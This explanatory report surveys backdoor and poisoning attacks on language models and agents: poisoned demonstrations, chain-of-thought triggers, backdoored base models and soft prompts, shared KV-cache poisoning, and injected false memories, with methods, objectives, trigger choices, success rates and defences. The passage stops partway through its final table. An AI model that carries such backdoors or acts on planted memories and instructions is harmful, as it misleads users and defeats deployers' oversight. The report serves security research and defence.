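Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, introduced an attack called ICLAttack. They gave models ten to twelve demonstrations and poisoned four to six of them by adding an irrelevant sentence, without changing any labels. The attack succeeded when a model put a test text containing that sentence in the attacker's chosen category, although the text belonged in another. On OPT models, a family released by Meta, average success was 95.0% across three classification tasks. Accuracy on clean texts barely changed. The attack also worked on much larger models,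 with 86.6% success on the 180-billion-weight Falcon. In a check on three OPT models, the sentence changed the answer less than 3% of the time when no demonstrations were poisoned.

Wen and colleagues had found almost no effect from poisoned demonstrations. Model size can't be the main reason, since ICLAttack succeeded on an OPT model slightly smaller than the GPT2-XL they had used. The trigger itself is a better explanation. Theirs was a single odd word at the start of each text. Zhao and colleagues varied the type and position of the trigger in film reviews, with these success rates:

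| Trigger | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence at the end | 98.7% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 85.2% |
| Rare word at the end | 40.4% | 52.8% | 85.0% | 57.1% | 23.1% |
| Sentence at the start | 9.9% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Sentence at a random position | 15.3% | 34.5% | 19.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

Both choices in the 2023 test were poor for an attacker. A trigger at the end of a review comes almost immediately before the label, which probably makes it easier for the model to connect the two. Wen and colleagues had varied only where the poisoned demonstration appeared in the prompt, not where the trigger appeared in the text.

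Their labels may also have weakened the attack. Each poisoned text had a false label, which the model had to accept even though it contradicted the text's plain meaning. Models often pay little attention to such labels. When He and colleagues replaced the labels in film-review demonstrations with random ones, the accuracy of Llama2-7B fell only from 88.6% to 82.1%. ICLAttack avoids the conflict because every poisoned review is correctly labelled negative. This also makes the attack harder to spot, since a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

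ICLAttack also used more demonstrations than the 2023 experiment, and its tasks had two to four categories rather than up to fourteen. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Damage without a trigger, and false steps in reasoning

He et al. designed ICLPoison to make the model generally less accurate. It changes up to five words, characters or tokens in each example and leaves the label alone. It tries small edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, and keeps the ones that most disturb the model's hidden states. It scores each edit by the layer that changes least, so that the disturbance reaches every layer.

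Synonym edits cut Llama2-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5% when the prompt included five demonstrations from a pool in which every example was poisoned. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have systematically chosen the wrong label or often failed to give a valid one. The same edits reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%, although the researchers had designed them using only Llama2-7B.

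An attacker would seldom control the whole pool of demonstrations. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by more than 7 percentage points when 10% of the pool was poisoned, and by about 15 points when 20% was. At 10%, five randomly chosen demonstrations have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one poisoned example, so most prompts in that test contained none. When GPT-4 reworded the poisoned examples, Llama2-7B's accuracy recovered to 52.1% for the synonym edits and to 80.2% for another version that added stray tokens to the end of each text.

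Agents often have to reason through several steps before acting, and simple backdoors work badly on tasks that require this. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked chain-of-thought prompts, in which each demonstration shows the reasoning before the answer. They added a trigger to the question in some of the demonstrations, inserted an extra reasoning step and changed the answer to match. In arithmetic problems, for example, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. They then gave the model new questions containing the trigger and measured success mainly by whether it produced the planted step.

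The attack's average success rate across six sets of reasoning problems was 76.6% on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Changing the answers without adding the extra step never raised success above 18.3%. The step provides a reason for the false answer that fits the rest of the calculation. The most effective share of poisoned demonstrations varied between tasks, but twenty trial questions were enough to find it.

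The attacker's exact answer appeared less often than the planted step, because the model also had to solve the original problem. GPT-4 produced the step 82% of the time and the exact answer 47% of the time on a set of difficult mathematics problems, with one of the triggers and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The trigger's position also mattered for some tasks. On a set of school-level word problems, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time with the trigger at the end of the question and 10% of the time with it at the beginning, but position made almost no difference on yes-or-no questions.

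Xiang and colleagues tried shuffling the steps in every demonstration as a defence. On the word problems, this cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 38%, but GPT-4's accuracy with clean demonstrations also fell, from 91% to 84%. Shuffling all the words in the reasoning nearly eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy to 54%.

An attacker with more space can supply more examples. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant does things it should refuse, and the model continues the pattern when the real request comes. A poisoned system prompt needs no examples, because the rule is written into the developer's standing instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier attack that hid a backdoor in the instructions for classifying film reviews. It succeeded 42% of the time on a model with 1.3 billion weights and 93% on one with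 6 billion. In another version of ICLAttack, the trigger is an altered form of the wording that introduces the label. The attacker uses it in some of the negative demonstrations and after the user's question, while the other demonstrations keep the normal wording, so the user doesn't have to type a trigger.

All these attacks require some control over the prompt. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker prepares the demonstrations, and Xiang and colleagues give the example of a dishonest supplier of ready-made prompts. Unless the trigger is part of the wording around the question, someone must also put it into the question itself. A fraudster who writes the complaint himself could do this.

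Tests on current models are scarce. Even *ICLShield*, from July 2025, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to represent commercial models. The older results differ on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. BadChain worked best on the model that reasoned best, which suggests that newer models could be more vulnerable to it. ICLPoison did much less damage to GPT-4 than to smaller models, perhaps because its edits were designed to disturb the hidden states of a different model. Neither trend will necessarily continue.

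### Backdoors that come with the base model

A retailer that writes its own prompt and checks every demonstration still has to trust the publisher of the base model. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, simulated a dishonest publisher. They fine-tuned models of 1.3 to 6 billion weights on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, penalizing large changes to the weights so that the models would keep most of their other abilities. They tested the backdoors with clean demonstrations and with prompt wording absent from the poisoned training.

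The backdoor's success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across tasks and models. When the task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, the backdoor in the largest model succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of twelve unfamiliar wordings. Prompts that made the model more accurate also tended to make the backdoor more reliable. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one may therefore strengthen an attack she doesn't know about.

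When the researchers could change the weights, they could remove the backdoor fairly easily, with as few as 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text. The original training took about 400,000 steps. The length of the attacker's backdoor training made no difference, but the choice of fine-tuning text did. In one 2.7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on books cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the original clean model. Web pages cut it to 13%, and Wikipedia articles only to 37%.

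Prompting alone did not reliably remove the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues could weaken it by inserting the trigger into the prompt's demonstrations while keeping the labels correct, which gave the model evidence that the trigger was irrelevant to the label. This helped less on larger models, and it requires the defender to know the trigger already. The only remedy that worked in this experiment changes the base model's weights, so a company that keeps the base model frozen cannot use it.

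Later studies give less reason to rely on fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors in one of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning. They also cite experiments on smaller models, in which a backdoor that produced gibberish survived further training, but most backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests did not.

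Their own backdoors were easier to remove. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 corrective examples reduced the German-language backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, 250 training steps brought it almost to zero. Both tests used German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A company that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't design its training data so precisely. But if the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, ordinary safety training would already oppose it by teaching the model to refuse them.

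Training on unrelated clean data can also remove a backdoor, but slowly. In the Llama experiments, the attack's success rate fell nearly to zero when 100,000 clean examples came after all the poison. The same amount of clean data did not stop the attack when the poison was spread evenly through it, probably because the poison kept restoring the link as clean training weakened it. For the retailer, the effect of one old batch of bad tickets may fade during later training, but a fraudster who submits a few every month could keep the backdoor working.

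### Dose, duration and reach

Four poisoned demonstrations can have as much effect as fifty or more poisoned training examples, but they are much harder to get into a prompt. Suppose the fraudster has planted 50 tickets among the retailer's 5,000. If the retailer tunes on all 5,000, the training data includes all 50 poisoned tickets, about the number needed in the GPT-3.5 experiments. If a developer instead picks twenty tickets at random as demonstrations, the expected number of poisoned ones is 0.2, and the chance of getting four or more is less than 1 in 20,000. Even four might not be enough among twenty, since ICLAttack poisoned more than a third of its demonstrations.

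Choosing demonstrations at random offers no protection if the attacker can edit the prompt or supply all the demonstrations. The protection from random choice also disappears if a program instead picks the demonstrations most similar to the customer's message, because a fraudster can write a poisoned ticket and later send a complaint that resembles it.

Poisoned data is easier to remove from a prompt than from tuned weights. Once the developer finds the bad demonstrations, she can delete them and they won't affect the next call, though refunds the agent has already paid may be unrecoverable. With tuned weights, the retailer has to identify the bad tickets and then train again without them.

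A backdoor in a tuned model can also affect every agent that runs on those weights, including agents whose prompts were written after the poisoning, whereas a poisoned prompt affects only the agents that use it. A backdoor in a popular base model can affect many companies at once, including those that never trained on any tickets.

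## What can an attacker hide in a soft prompt?

A company that uses a soft prompt leaves the base model frozen, but it still trains the prompt, and training can give the prompt a backdoor. If someone suspects the prompt, the company can easily delete or replace it without touching the model, because it is a small separate file. But there is little to raise suspicion, because a soft prompt consists only of numbers. A developer can't read through it as she could read demonstrations, where she might notice a ticket that grants an unconditional refund.

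Someone checking a soft prompt can test how the agent behaves with it in place, but ordinary questions won't expose a backdoor, and guessing the trigger takes too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 triggers of one token and 2.5 billion of two.

### Training a prompt to do two things

The same vectors p accompany every message, whether or not it contains the trigger. For a backdoor to work, the frozen model has to react to the combination of p and the trigger, much as it would react to a written instruction to approve a refund whenever a message names a certain product. An attacker who trains the prompt looks for numbers that have this effect and leave all other answers alone:

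minimise over p: Σ_clean −log P_θ(y | [p; x]) + Σ_poisoned −log P_θ(y* | [p; x + τ])

Here τ is the trigger and y* is the reply the attacker wants. The sum over clean examples keeps the prompt accurate on ordinary messages, and the sum over poisoned examples trains it to produce y* when the trigger appears.

In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) imagined an attacker who trains prompts as a service. A customer uploads a few examples, and the attacker returns a prompt that works well but has a backdoor. Their tasks had only 16 training examples per category, or 32 in total for the four tasks with two categories. With so little data, older backdoor methods tended to ruin the prompt's accuracy. Two of them planted backdoors that worked very often but cut accuracy on the two-category tasks to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

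Cai and colleagues avoided this by choosing triggers carefully. They took fragments of training texts from the target category and kept those that a clean model scored as most typical of it. They dropped any fragment that the model represented similarly to texts from other categories. During training, the method learned which of the remaining triggers worked best with each text.

The researchers counted only texts that the model classified correctly without the trigger, and the attack succeeded if adding the trigger made the model misclassify the text. With two poisoned examples among 32, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time on three of the tasks. Across a fuller set of results covering five tasks and two soft-prompt methods, the success rate ranged from 89% to 99%, and accuracy on clean texts ranged from 85% to 92%.

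These figures probably overstate what a soft prompt can hold by itself. Cai and colleagues trained the base model's weights as well as the prompt, so some of the backdoor may have been in the weights. Their triggers were also associated with the target category before any poisoning, so they might have changed some answers even without a backdoor.

Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, did keep the base model frozen. Their attacker is a prompt engineer who trains a prompt and supplies it to others. The attacker poisons 5% of the training examples and chooses target words that the model already considers plausible answers to the task, excluding the correct ones. The trigger starts as a placeholder, and the method searches for it and the prompt together:

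choose τ to minimise L_b(p*(τ), τ), where p*(τ) minimises L_p(p, τ)

L_p is the prompt's training loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. L_b is large when the model is unlikely to produce the attacker's words in response to the trigger. The method alternates between training the prompt with the current trigger and searching for replacement trigger tokens that lower L_b. The prompt and trigger have to adapt to each other because a short prompt has little capacity to learn a second task.

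Yao and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a test question contained the trigger and the model answered with one of the attacker's words. The success rate was above 90% for all three base models, three prompt methods and six datasets. On LLaMA-7B with MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 100% for both kinds of soft prompt and 93.2% for a text prompt that an algorithm assembled from real tokens. The backdoor reduced accuracy on questions without the trigger by less than 10% in every case, and the drop was smaller for soft prompts than for text prompts.

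The gap between 100% and 93.2% is weak evidence that soft prompts are easier to poison. The text prompt had four tokens, while the soft prompts had 10 to 32 vectors. The text prompt also worked badly without a trigger: its accuracy on MNLI was only 47%, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

In both studies, the attacker runs the training and can tailor the trigger to the model. The fraudster who submits refund tickets can do neither, so he has to pick a product name and hope it works. Wen and colleagues' 2023 test was closer to his situation because it used a fixed trigger word instead of searching for an effective one. Their soft prompts still acquired backdoors when at least 10% of the data was poisoned.

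### Hiding the prompt in a model file

An attacker can also deliver a soft prompt to people who don't know what one is. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, trained a single vector on a frozen model, then replaced one token's entry in the model's embedding table with that vector. The model uses the attacker's vector whenever that token appears in the text and otherwise runs exactly as before. The attacker then republishes the model for people to download.

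The SOS attacker does all the training in advance, whereas someone who poisons tuning data adds examples to training that another person controls and has to compete with that person's clean examples. Because the vector is absent from ordinary texts, the SOS attacker can drop the clean sum from the objective, and needs neither clean data nor knowledge of what the victim will use the model for. If a retailer later trains its own soft prompt on the downloaded copy, the planted entry remains because that training leaves the embedding table frozen.

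Ten training examples were usually enough to plant a behaviour. One vector made Vicuna-7B, an open model, reply with exactly the attacker's chosen sentence to 999 of 1,000 test instructions. Another made four open models answer in the style of a pirate, with success rates of 84% to 99%, which shows that the planted behaviour can adapt to the question. The models' scores on standard language tasks did not change.

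A third vector was meant to make models answer harmful questions they would normally refuse. It succeeded on 96 of 100 questions with Vicuna-7B and 60 with Llama 2. A well-known method that searches for a text trigger rather than a vector succeeded on 51 and 21. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to vectors being able to take any value, while text is limited to existing tokens. Using several vectors raised the Llama 2 figure to 88.

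The attack can also leak data. Yang and colleagues trained a vector that makes a model repeat its system prompt, and Mistral-7B reproduced 98 of 100 exactly. If the retailer had put the address ticket in its system prompt as a demonstration, anyone who knew the right token could probably obtain the customer's address.

A filter that deletes out-of-place words removed 99% of triggers when the trigger was an unusual character, but as few as 3% when it was an everyday word of thanks. Comparing the model file with the original should work better, because one row of the embedding table differs. Yang and colleagues say that their attack leaves the weights unchanged, but they count the embedding table separately. The comparison is harder for a quantised copy, in which the model's numbers are rounded to save memory, because rounding changes many other entries too.

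Such copies are popular. Yang and colleagues report that a single user's quantised version of one Llama 2 model had about 248,000 downloads in March 2024, compared with about 1.41 million for the official version.

### A clean prompt on a backdoored model

A retailer that trains its own soft prompt on tickets it has checked can still end up with a backdoor if the base model came with one. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studied how this happens in BERT and RoBERTa, older models often used for classification. These models turn a text x into an output vector f(x), and a final step converts that vector into a label.

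An attacker who publishes a base model doesn't know which labels its users will want. The attacker therefore trains it to produce a fixed vector v whenever the trigger t is present:

f(x + t) ≈ v for every text x, while f(x) stays normal

The user then trains a soft prompt on clean data. The clean texts don't contain the trigger, and the weights that link it to v are frozen, so training leaves that link intact. When the trigger appears, the model produces roughly v regardless of the rest of the text, and the final step assigns v a label. To make a useful label more likely, the attacker plants several triggers with different vectors, then queries the finished system to see which label each one produces. A spammer, for example, would keep a trigger that gets messages past a spam filter.

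Wei and colleagues planted six triggers in each model and counted an attack as successful if any of them made the model misclassify a text. The success rate exceeded 99% in 39 of their 72 experiments, but was as low as 11% in one. In a separate test on news topics, the backdoor in a RoBERTa model gradually faded as they fine-tuned the model on more examples, but it stayed strong when they trained only a soft prompt.

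The detector LMSanitator searches for v instead of the trigger. Words are hard to search for because, unlike vectors, they can't be adjusted in small steps. The detector inserts a few trainable vectors into clean sentences, in effect using a soft prompt as a probe. It trains them to move the model's output as far as possible from its normal value and to make the outputs for different sentences as similar as possible, because a planted trigger has both effects. If the probe finds an output vector with these properties, the detector reports a backdoor.

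The detector correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models. It flagged 29 of the 480 clean models as backdoored and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Given more time on another set of models, it found 239 of 252 planted vectors.

A company that wants to keep using a suspect model can also use LMSanitator to monitor it. The monitor compares the signs of the numbers in each output with those in the known vectors. If more than 80% of the signs match, it removes words from the input until the match disappears. Because the weights are frozen, the planted vector v stays almost the same after prompt tuning, so a vector found beforehand still identifies the trigger. Monitoring cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in 50 of the 72 experiments. This was a best case, because the researchers gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed.

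An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can try to evade it by training the model to produce more varied outputs when the trigger is present. In one version of this attack, LMSanitator flagged only 3% of the backdoored models, but the attack succeeded only 41% of the time, and a trigger produced its intended label only 18% of the time. The larger uncertainty is whether LMSanitator works on agents, which write text and call tools, because a backdoor in an agent need not produce one fixed vector.

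### Do companies use other people's soft prompts?

Wei and colleagues doubt that many people would download a soft prompt from a stranger, since training one takes few resources. Yao and colleagues argue that prompts are valuable assets with a market, but PromptBase, the marketplace they cite, sells prompts written in words. A ready-made soft prompt also has to match the buyer's model. Wang and colleagues trained one on a compressed version of Llama 2, which then classified 79% of film reviews correctly. When they used the same prompt with the full-sized Llama 2, accuracy was 55%, compared with 79% without a soft prompt.

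vLLM, a widely used program for running models on one's own servers, has included a function that loads soft prompt files from a local disk or from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models. A company could therefore load a stranger's soft prompt, though the function's existence isn't evidence that many companies do.

There is better evidence that providers train soft prompts for customers, which Wang and colleagues say is becoming more common in commercial services like NVIDIA's. Such a provider has the same access as the attacker in *BadPrompt*, though nothing suggests that any provider has abused it. For a company running a downloaded model, a tampered copy of the model seems a more likely danger than a tampered prompt file, because many people download copies from third parties.

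The language models in these backdoor experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for the models a company would use in 2026. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still lists PoisonPrompt among the main prompt backdoors. More recent research has examined image models. *BadBone* (2026) concerns backdoored base models that users adapt with visual prompts, which is the image-model version of the problem LMSanitator addresses. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SWARM, that uses an extra "switch token" to turn a prompt's backdoor on or off. If a similar switch worked in a language model, testing the prompt with the switch off would not reveal the backdoor, even if the tester guessed the trigger.

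### What a tuned prompt reveals about its data

Wang and colleagues designed POST to let customers train soft prompts without handing their data to the model's provider. The provider gives the customer a small, compressed version of its model. The customer trains a soft prompt on that version and sends back only the prompt, which the provider adapts to the full model using public data. With Llama 2, the adapted prompt reached 90% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 95% for a prompt trained directly on the full model.

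The provider never sees the retailer's tickets, but it receives numbers that depend on them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a soft prompt reveals which records it was trained on. They used an attack called LiRA, in which the attacker trains extra models on data the attacker controls, including a given record for some models but not others. The attacker then checks which group's responses to that record are more like the target's.

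The attack used only eight of these extra models and reached an AUC of 0.561 for a prompt trained on film reviews with RoBERTa-base. Guessing gives 0.5, so the leak is small, consistent with the PrivAuditor result for soft prompts under a plain attack. Training the prompt with PromptDPSGD, which adds differential privacy, reduced the AUC to 0.526.

The leak can be much larger when a prompt fits its training data too closely. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested learned prompts for image models, and its best attack correctly judged whether an image was in the training data 93% of the time on one dataset. Training for too long or on too little data made the problem worse, so a retailer's prompt trained on a few dozen tickets may leak more than the film-review prompt. The study also found that overall facts about the training data were harder to hide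 than individual records. For the retailer, such a fact might be the share of complaints about one product. Adding enough noise to the prompt to hide these facts made it far less useful.

### Attacks on cached states

Two attacks from 2026 use numbers that closely resemble a trained prefix, but they target a server's temporary cache rather than trained prompts. As a model reads a text, each layer calculates vectors called keys and values for every token, and later tokens draw on them. Prefix tuning supplies trained keys and values. A server normally calculates keys and values from the text and stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them.

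Some servers share this cache between users and reuse the stored values for a passage whenever it reappears. This is risky because those values also depend on the text that came before the passage when the server first read it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HijackKV*, exploited this by placing an optimised text before a common document, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The attacker's text influenced the values that the server stored for the document. When another user's prompt included the same document, the server reused those values and the model behaved as the attacker intended, although that user's own prompt contained no malicious text.

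The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average with a single attempt, and it still worked when the server recalculated up to half of the stored values. It requires a server that shares stored values between users and reuses them at any position. A server that reuses values only when everything before them is identical would not pass the contaminated document to a user whose prompt lacked the attacker's text.

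*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on systems that store the cached values of past reasoning to help with later questions. The attacker uses only the chat interface. Misleading reasoning comes first, followed by a harmless-looking answer, and the system discards the reasoning but keeps the answer's cached values. In tests on three open models, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's exact question, and up to 46% of the time in a more realistic system that retrieved stored reasoning for related questions. A safety filter that read the stored answers flagged only 1% of them, because the harmful influence was in the cached values and not in the text.

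## How does a false record enter an agent's memory and change later behaviour?

An agent with an episodic memory writes part of its own future prompt, so the fraudster with the refund ticket no longer needs a developer to pick the ticket as a demonstration or train on it. He needs the agent to save the ticket and then retrieve it in response to a later message.

### Written, retrieved, acted on

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into three stages. Call the memory M, the procedure that writes to it W, the search R and the model G. The agent first handles an input U* that contains the attacker's material, which turns the memory into M′, and later handles an innocent input U′. For the false record m to do its work,

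the agent has to write it: m ∈ W(U*, M)

the search has to retrieve it: m ∈ R(U′, M′)

and the model's output y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)) has to serve the attacker's aim. The chance of all three is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 51% of the time. Researchers have used "attack success rate" to mean the success rate of the first stage, the last stage or the whole attack.

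### Direct edits to the store

The early attacks assumed a well-placed attacker. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can add records directly to the store, perhaps because another company hosts it or because the agent searches a public source that anyone can edit. Each planted record pairs an ordinary request, modified to include a trigger, with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The victim's later request must also contain the trigger.

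The hard part is retrieval, since the store may hold thousands of genuine records that resemble the request more closely. Chen and colleagues search for trigger words that move any request containing them into an empty region of the embedding space, where only the planted records lie. Write E(q ⊕ τ) for the embedding of a request q with the trigger τ, c_n for the centres of clusters of ordinary records, and ē for the average embedding of triggered requests. The search then solves

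minimise over τ: −average ‖E(q ⊕ τ) − c_n‖ + λ · average ‖E(q ⊕ τ) − ē‖

The first term pushes triggered requests away from ordinary records, the second pulls them close to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Two constraints keep the trigger readable and make the harmful action likely. The calculation requires an embedding model, but triggers found with one embedding model often worked with others.

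The experiments covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. On average, the search returned only poisoned records for 81.2% of triggered requests, and 62.6% of these requests ended in the harm the attacker wanted. The success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract therefore matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harm. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

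The attack needed very few poisoned records. The driving agent's store held 20 among about 23,000, and even a single one gave an average retrieval rate of 62%. The claim that poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store is wrong for the health-records agent, which had 2 among about 700. That agent's results also weaken the 62.6% figure. With Llama 3, it took the planted action in only 8% to 22% of cases after retrieving a poisoned record, yet the study counted 66% to 69% of tests as ending in harm. The study doesn't report how often tests ended this way without an attack, so the agent might have failed some of them anyway.

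### Ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for both direct access to the memory store and a trigger in the victim's request. Their attack, MINJA, requires only a user account. It assumes that all users share one memory and that the agent saves the attacker's sessions, which in their design depends on the user's own feedback.

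Suppose an attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation, and the session is saved to memory. He then asks similar questions, shortening the explanation each time. The agent retrieves the earlier sessions and copies the missing reasoning from them. Eventually, the memory contains plain questions about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records because her question resembles theirs, and it copies their reasoning. The patient's identifier acts as the trigger, and the doctor includes it as a normal part of her question.

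Dong and colleagues ran MINJA against a shopping agent, a health-records agent and an agent for multiple-choice questions, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack produced the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attack mainly depends on users sharing one memory, which is likely with a support agent because a retailer wants one customer's case to help with the next.

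### Material the agent only reads

By May 2026, an attacker could poison an agent's memory without talking to the agent. In the sleeper memory poisoning that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the attacker uses indirect prompt injection, placing a passage in a web page, email or shared document that the user asks an assistant to read. The passage leads the assistant to save a false statement about the user, for example that she prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations, and the document is no longer needed once the statement is saved.

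Researchers built one reusable passage for many documents and aims by repeatedly having one language model propose wordings and a second criticise the failures. The attacker can also rephrase the false memory so that its embedding is closer to those of expected user requests.

The tests used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and an aim. In 500 pairs, the aim concerned what the assistant says or believes, and assistants that write their own memories saved the false record 64% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. The other 200 aims concerned actions with tools, and the table gives their rate at each stage when the later task was related to the planted memory.

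| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The abstract's range of 60% to 89% comes from the last column. Multiplying the rates across each row gives about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers ran the complete chain, the planted action followed in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks. The multiplied and measured rates can differ because the later-stage tests used memories that models had saved on direct request, which may be worded differently from those an attack produces. For aims about speech and belief, the complete chain succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time.

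The search retrieved the planted memory for 13% to 18% of unrelated tool tasks, and the complete attack succeeded in at most 5% of them. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a poisoned memory works best when it looks like useful background for the current task, because the model can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that live products can be poisoned, but not how often an average attack would succeed.

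### Reported cases

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists three examples from commercial systems. In February 2025, the security researcher Rehberger described how prompt injection could plant memories in Google's Gemini. In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, reported that indirect prompt injection could poison the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers reported on what they call AI recommendation poisoning, which means planting lasting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit.

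In Microsoft's case, a seller gains without stealing anything if an assistant remembers its brand as the user's favourite. The user may never notice that the advice has changed.

### What makes an agent save something

In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues found four ways that agents come to write such records. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, even when the instruction comes from a web page. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt to keep whatever seems relevant. It may summarise a long conversation when the context window fills up, and keep the summary. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. In the last three, the model decides what to keep, so the attacker's text only has to look worth keeping.

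The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. It was run on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The reported "attack success rate", 50.46% on average, is only the share of cases in which the agent wrote the false record to memory. Of the records written, 41.05% influenced a related task in a later session. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives the share of all attempts that influenced a later task. Each cell below gives the write rate, the later influence rate and their product.

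| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% / 8.1% | 42.7% / 86.3% / 36.8% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% / 13.8% / 9.4% | 76.0% / 92.8% / 70.5% |
| One claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% / 11.3% / 5.1% | 85.2% / 69.9% / 59.5% |
| A false fact that looks useful | 8.3% / 5.9% / 0.5% | 64.5% / 42.1% / 27.2% |
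| A forged record of a past success | 31.7% / 11.7% / 3.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% / 26.0% |
| A task that the agent turns into a skill | not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% / 36.0% |

Averaged over the classes, about 5% of attempts succeeded fully on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the difference comes from the surrounding program. Hermes saves more freely and starts summarising after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry reaches the model without a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviours that help an agent on long projects also make it easier to poison.

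The figures come from a single model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the poisoned text into the prompt with a label instead of letting the agent fetch it. Real deployments could do better or worse.

### Forged successes

An agent stores memories of past tasks so that it can repeat what worked. A forged record of success can therefore change its later behaviour if the agent simply copies the recorded action, whereas the model has to believe a false fact before acting on it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes an attack called MemoryGraft that exploits agents' tendency to repeat past successes by planting such records.

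In one MPBench example, the forged record describes setting up a data pipeline. Most of the steps are sensible, but one fetches a configuration file from an address the attacker controls. The record ends by noting that the pipeline started successfully, and it contains no instruction that a filter might catch. If the agent turns the task into a skill, the attacker's step can become permanent. Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions build on the attacker's step.

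The refund ticket can be genuine. The employee granted the refund and the case was closed, so an agent that stores resolved complaints with their outcomes would record it as a success.

### Memories that summarise and select

AgentPoison and MINJA were designed for memory stores that keep a session more or less as it happened. Many newer systems first use a language model to select the important facts, reword them and discard the rest. Two unrelated papers from 2026, both titled *MemPoison*, examine how this affects such attacks.

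Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, presented an attack designed to survive the processing. They compared it with the older ones on a plain store and on three systems that select and rewrite, usually planting one record among 2,000 ordinary ones. Every attacker could act only through conversation. These are the shares of triggered or targeted requests, put to a personal assistant, for which the answer followed the attacker's content:

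| Attack | Plain store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
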